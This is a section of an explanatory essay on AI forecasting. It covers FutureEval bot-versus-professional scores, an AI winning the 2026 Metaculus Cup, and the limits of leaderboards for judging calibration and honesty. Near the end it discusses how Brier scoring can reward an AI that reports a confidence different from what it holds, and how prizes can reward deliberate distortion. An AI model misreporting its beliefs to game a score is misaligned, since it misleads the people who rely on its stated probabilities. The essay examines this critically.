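| Q1 2025 | −17.7 | −28.3 to −7.0 |
| Q2 2025 | −20.03 | −28.63 to −11.41 |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | −4.87 to 2.37 |

If every question had a yes-or-no answer, a score of −20 would mean the bots typically gave the actual outcome 18% less probability than the professionals did. At −1.25, the difference would be about 1%, such as 59.3% from the bots and 60% from the professionals. The spring comparison used 99 questions, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.247). The professionals did better on 64% of the questions, but when the bots did better, it was often by a larger margin.

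*FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026), published in December, reports an even closer score of −0.26. Neither the professionals' lead nor the change since spring is statistically significant. Small changes between seasons mean little because the questions differed, but the improvement since 2025 is too large to dismiss as luck.

Individual bots did not come as close to the professionals. In spring 2026, nine of the ten professionals ranked above every bot, and in summer four did. One reason may be that taking the median helped the bots more than the professionals, who could already see each other's forecasts and discuss each question, at least in the 2025 tournament. Taking the median worked only with good bots. In the summer tournament, the median of all 274 bots scored −12.08 against the professionals.

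Good Judgment wrote in July that professionals had beaten AI by a large margin in every Metaculus comparison. That was true of the results published by then, but the spring analysis didn't come out until September.

### An AI wins the Metaculus Cup

On 5 September 2026, an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Hundreds of people and bots forecast the same questions, such as the price of oil or whether a US state would restrict new data centres. The winning bot's developer, Jeffrey Liang, estimates that he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it, yet it beat systems from four well-funded startups.

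The win is good evidence that a cheap AI system can compete with strong human forecasters on questions that settle within four months, but weaker evidence that the winner is better than the best human forecasters, because many of them may not have entered. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) compares such results to exhibition matches, even though he works with Preseen, a company that builds AI forecasters. Results can also vary widely between AI systems. In the spring cup, Preseen's system came third and one of Metaculus's own bots came 33rd.

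We can learn little from these results about forecasts over several years or about conditional questions, such as how a new law would affect crime. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the Forecasting Research Institute tested them about a year earlier, and that experts there thought top superforecasters were still ahead.

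### Calibration and honesty on the leaderboards

Metaculus (2026) says that FutureEval's scoring covers accuracy, calibration and discrimination (also called resolution). But a single score combines them, so a bot's rank can't show whether it is well calibrated. ForecastBench's index has the same limitation.

Metaculus (2026) used Platt scaling to adjust the probabilities that bots gave in these tournaments in the first half of 2025. This method fits the same kind of curve that Le used for market prices. Metaculus reports that the adjustment improved the average Brier score by 0.016 on yes-or-no questions and by 0.005 on multiple-choice ones, so the bots were miscalibrated in a consistent enough way for a simple formula to help. For comparison, Bastani and colleagues estimated that the best models on ForecastBench improved by 0.016 in a year, though on different questions.

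ForecastBench publishes the forecasts and outcomes behind its leaderboard, so anyone can draw a reliability diagram for an entry. But about half of the market questions had prices within five percentage points of 0% or 100%, which leaves fewer forecasts to test the middle of the range. An entrant that copied the market prices would also have the same calibration as the market, even if it could not judge its own uncertainty.

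A high rank is even weaker evidence of honesty, because the scoring uses only reports and outcomes. On any board that used the Brier score, the overconfident reviewer that reported less confidence than it had would rank above an otherwise identical reviewer that reported its true confidence. Sempere and Lawsen also found that tournament prizes can reward deliberate distortion. Copying a market price isn't necessarily dishonest, though, because a forecaster that trusts the market more than its own analysis may believe the price.

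It is also unclear whose belief an AI system's reported probability should match. Cassi's system collects forecasts from several models, and another model then analyzes their reasoning and produces the final number. In the autumn 2025 FutureEval tournament, 86% of the prize-winning developers combined several forecasts, and 38% capped their bots' probabilities to limit the damage from a confident mistake. Suppose a model outputs 99% and its developer's program submits 95%. The submitted number may be the better forecast, but it isn't the model's own report. The leaderboard scores only the 95%, so we can't use it to judge whether the 99% was honest.

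Some of these systems also bet real money. Hindustan Times reports that the startup FutureSearch bets on Kalshi when its AI's forecast differs from the market price, and had made 6% on a $100,000 portfolio since June. That profit could be luck, but the bets could still show whether the system acts on the probabilities it reports. If it forecast a 60% chance for an event on Metaculus while buying contracts on the same event at 75 cents, its forecast and its bet would contradict each other. Nobody seems to have published a comparison of the system's bets and forecasts.
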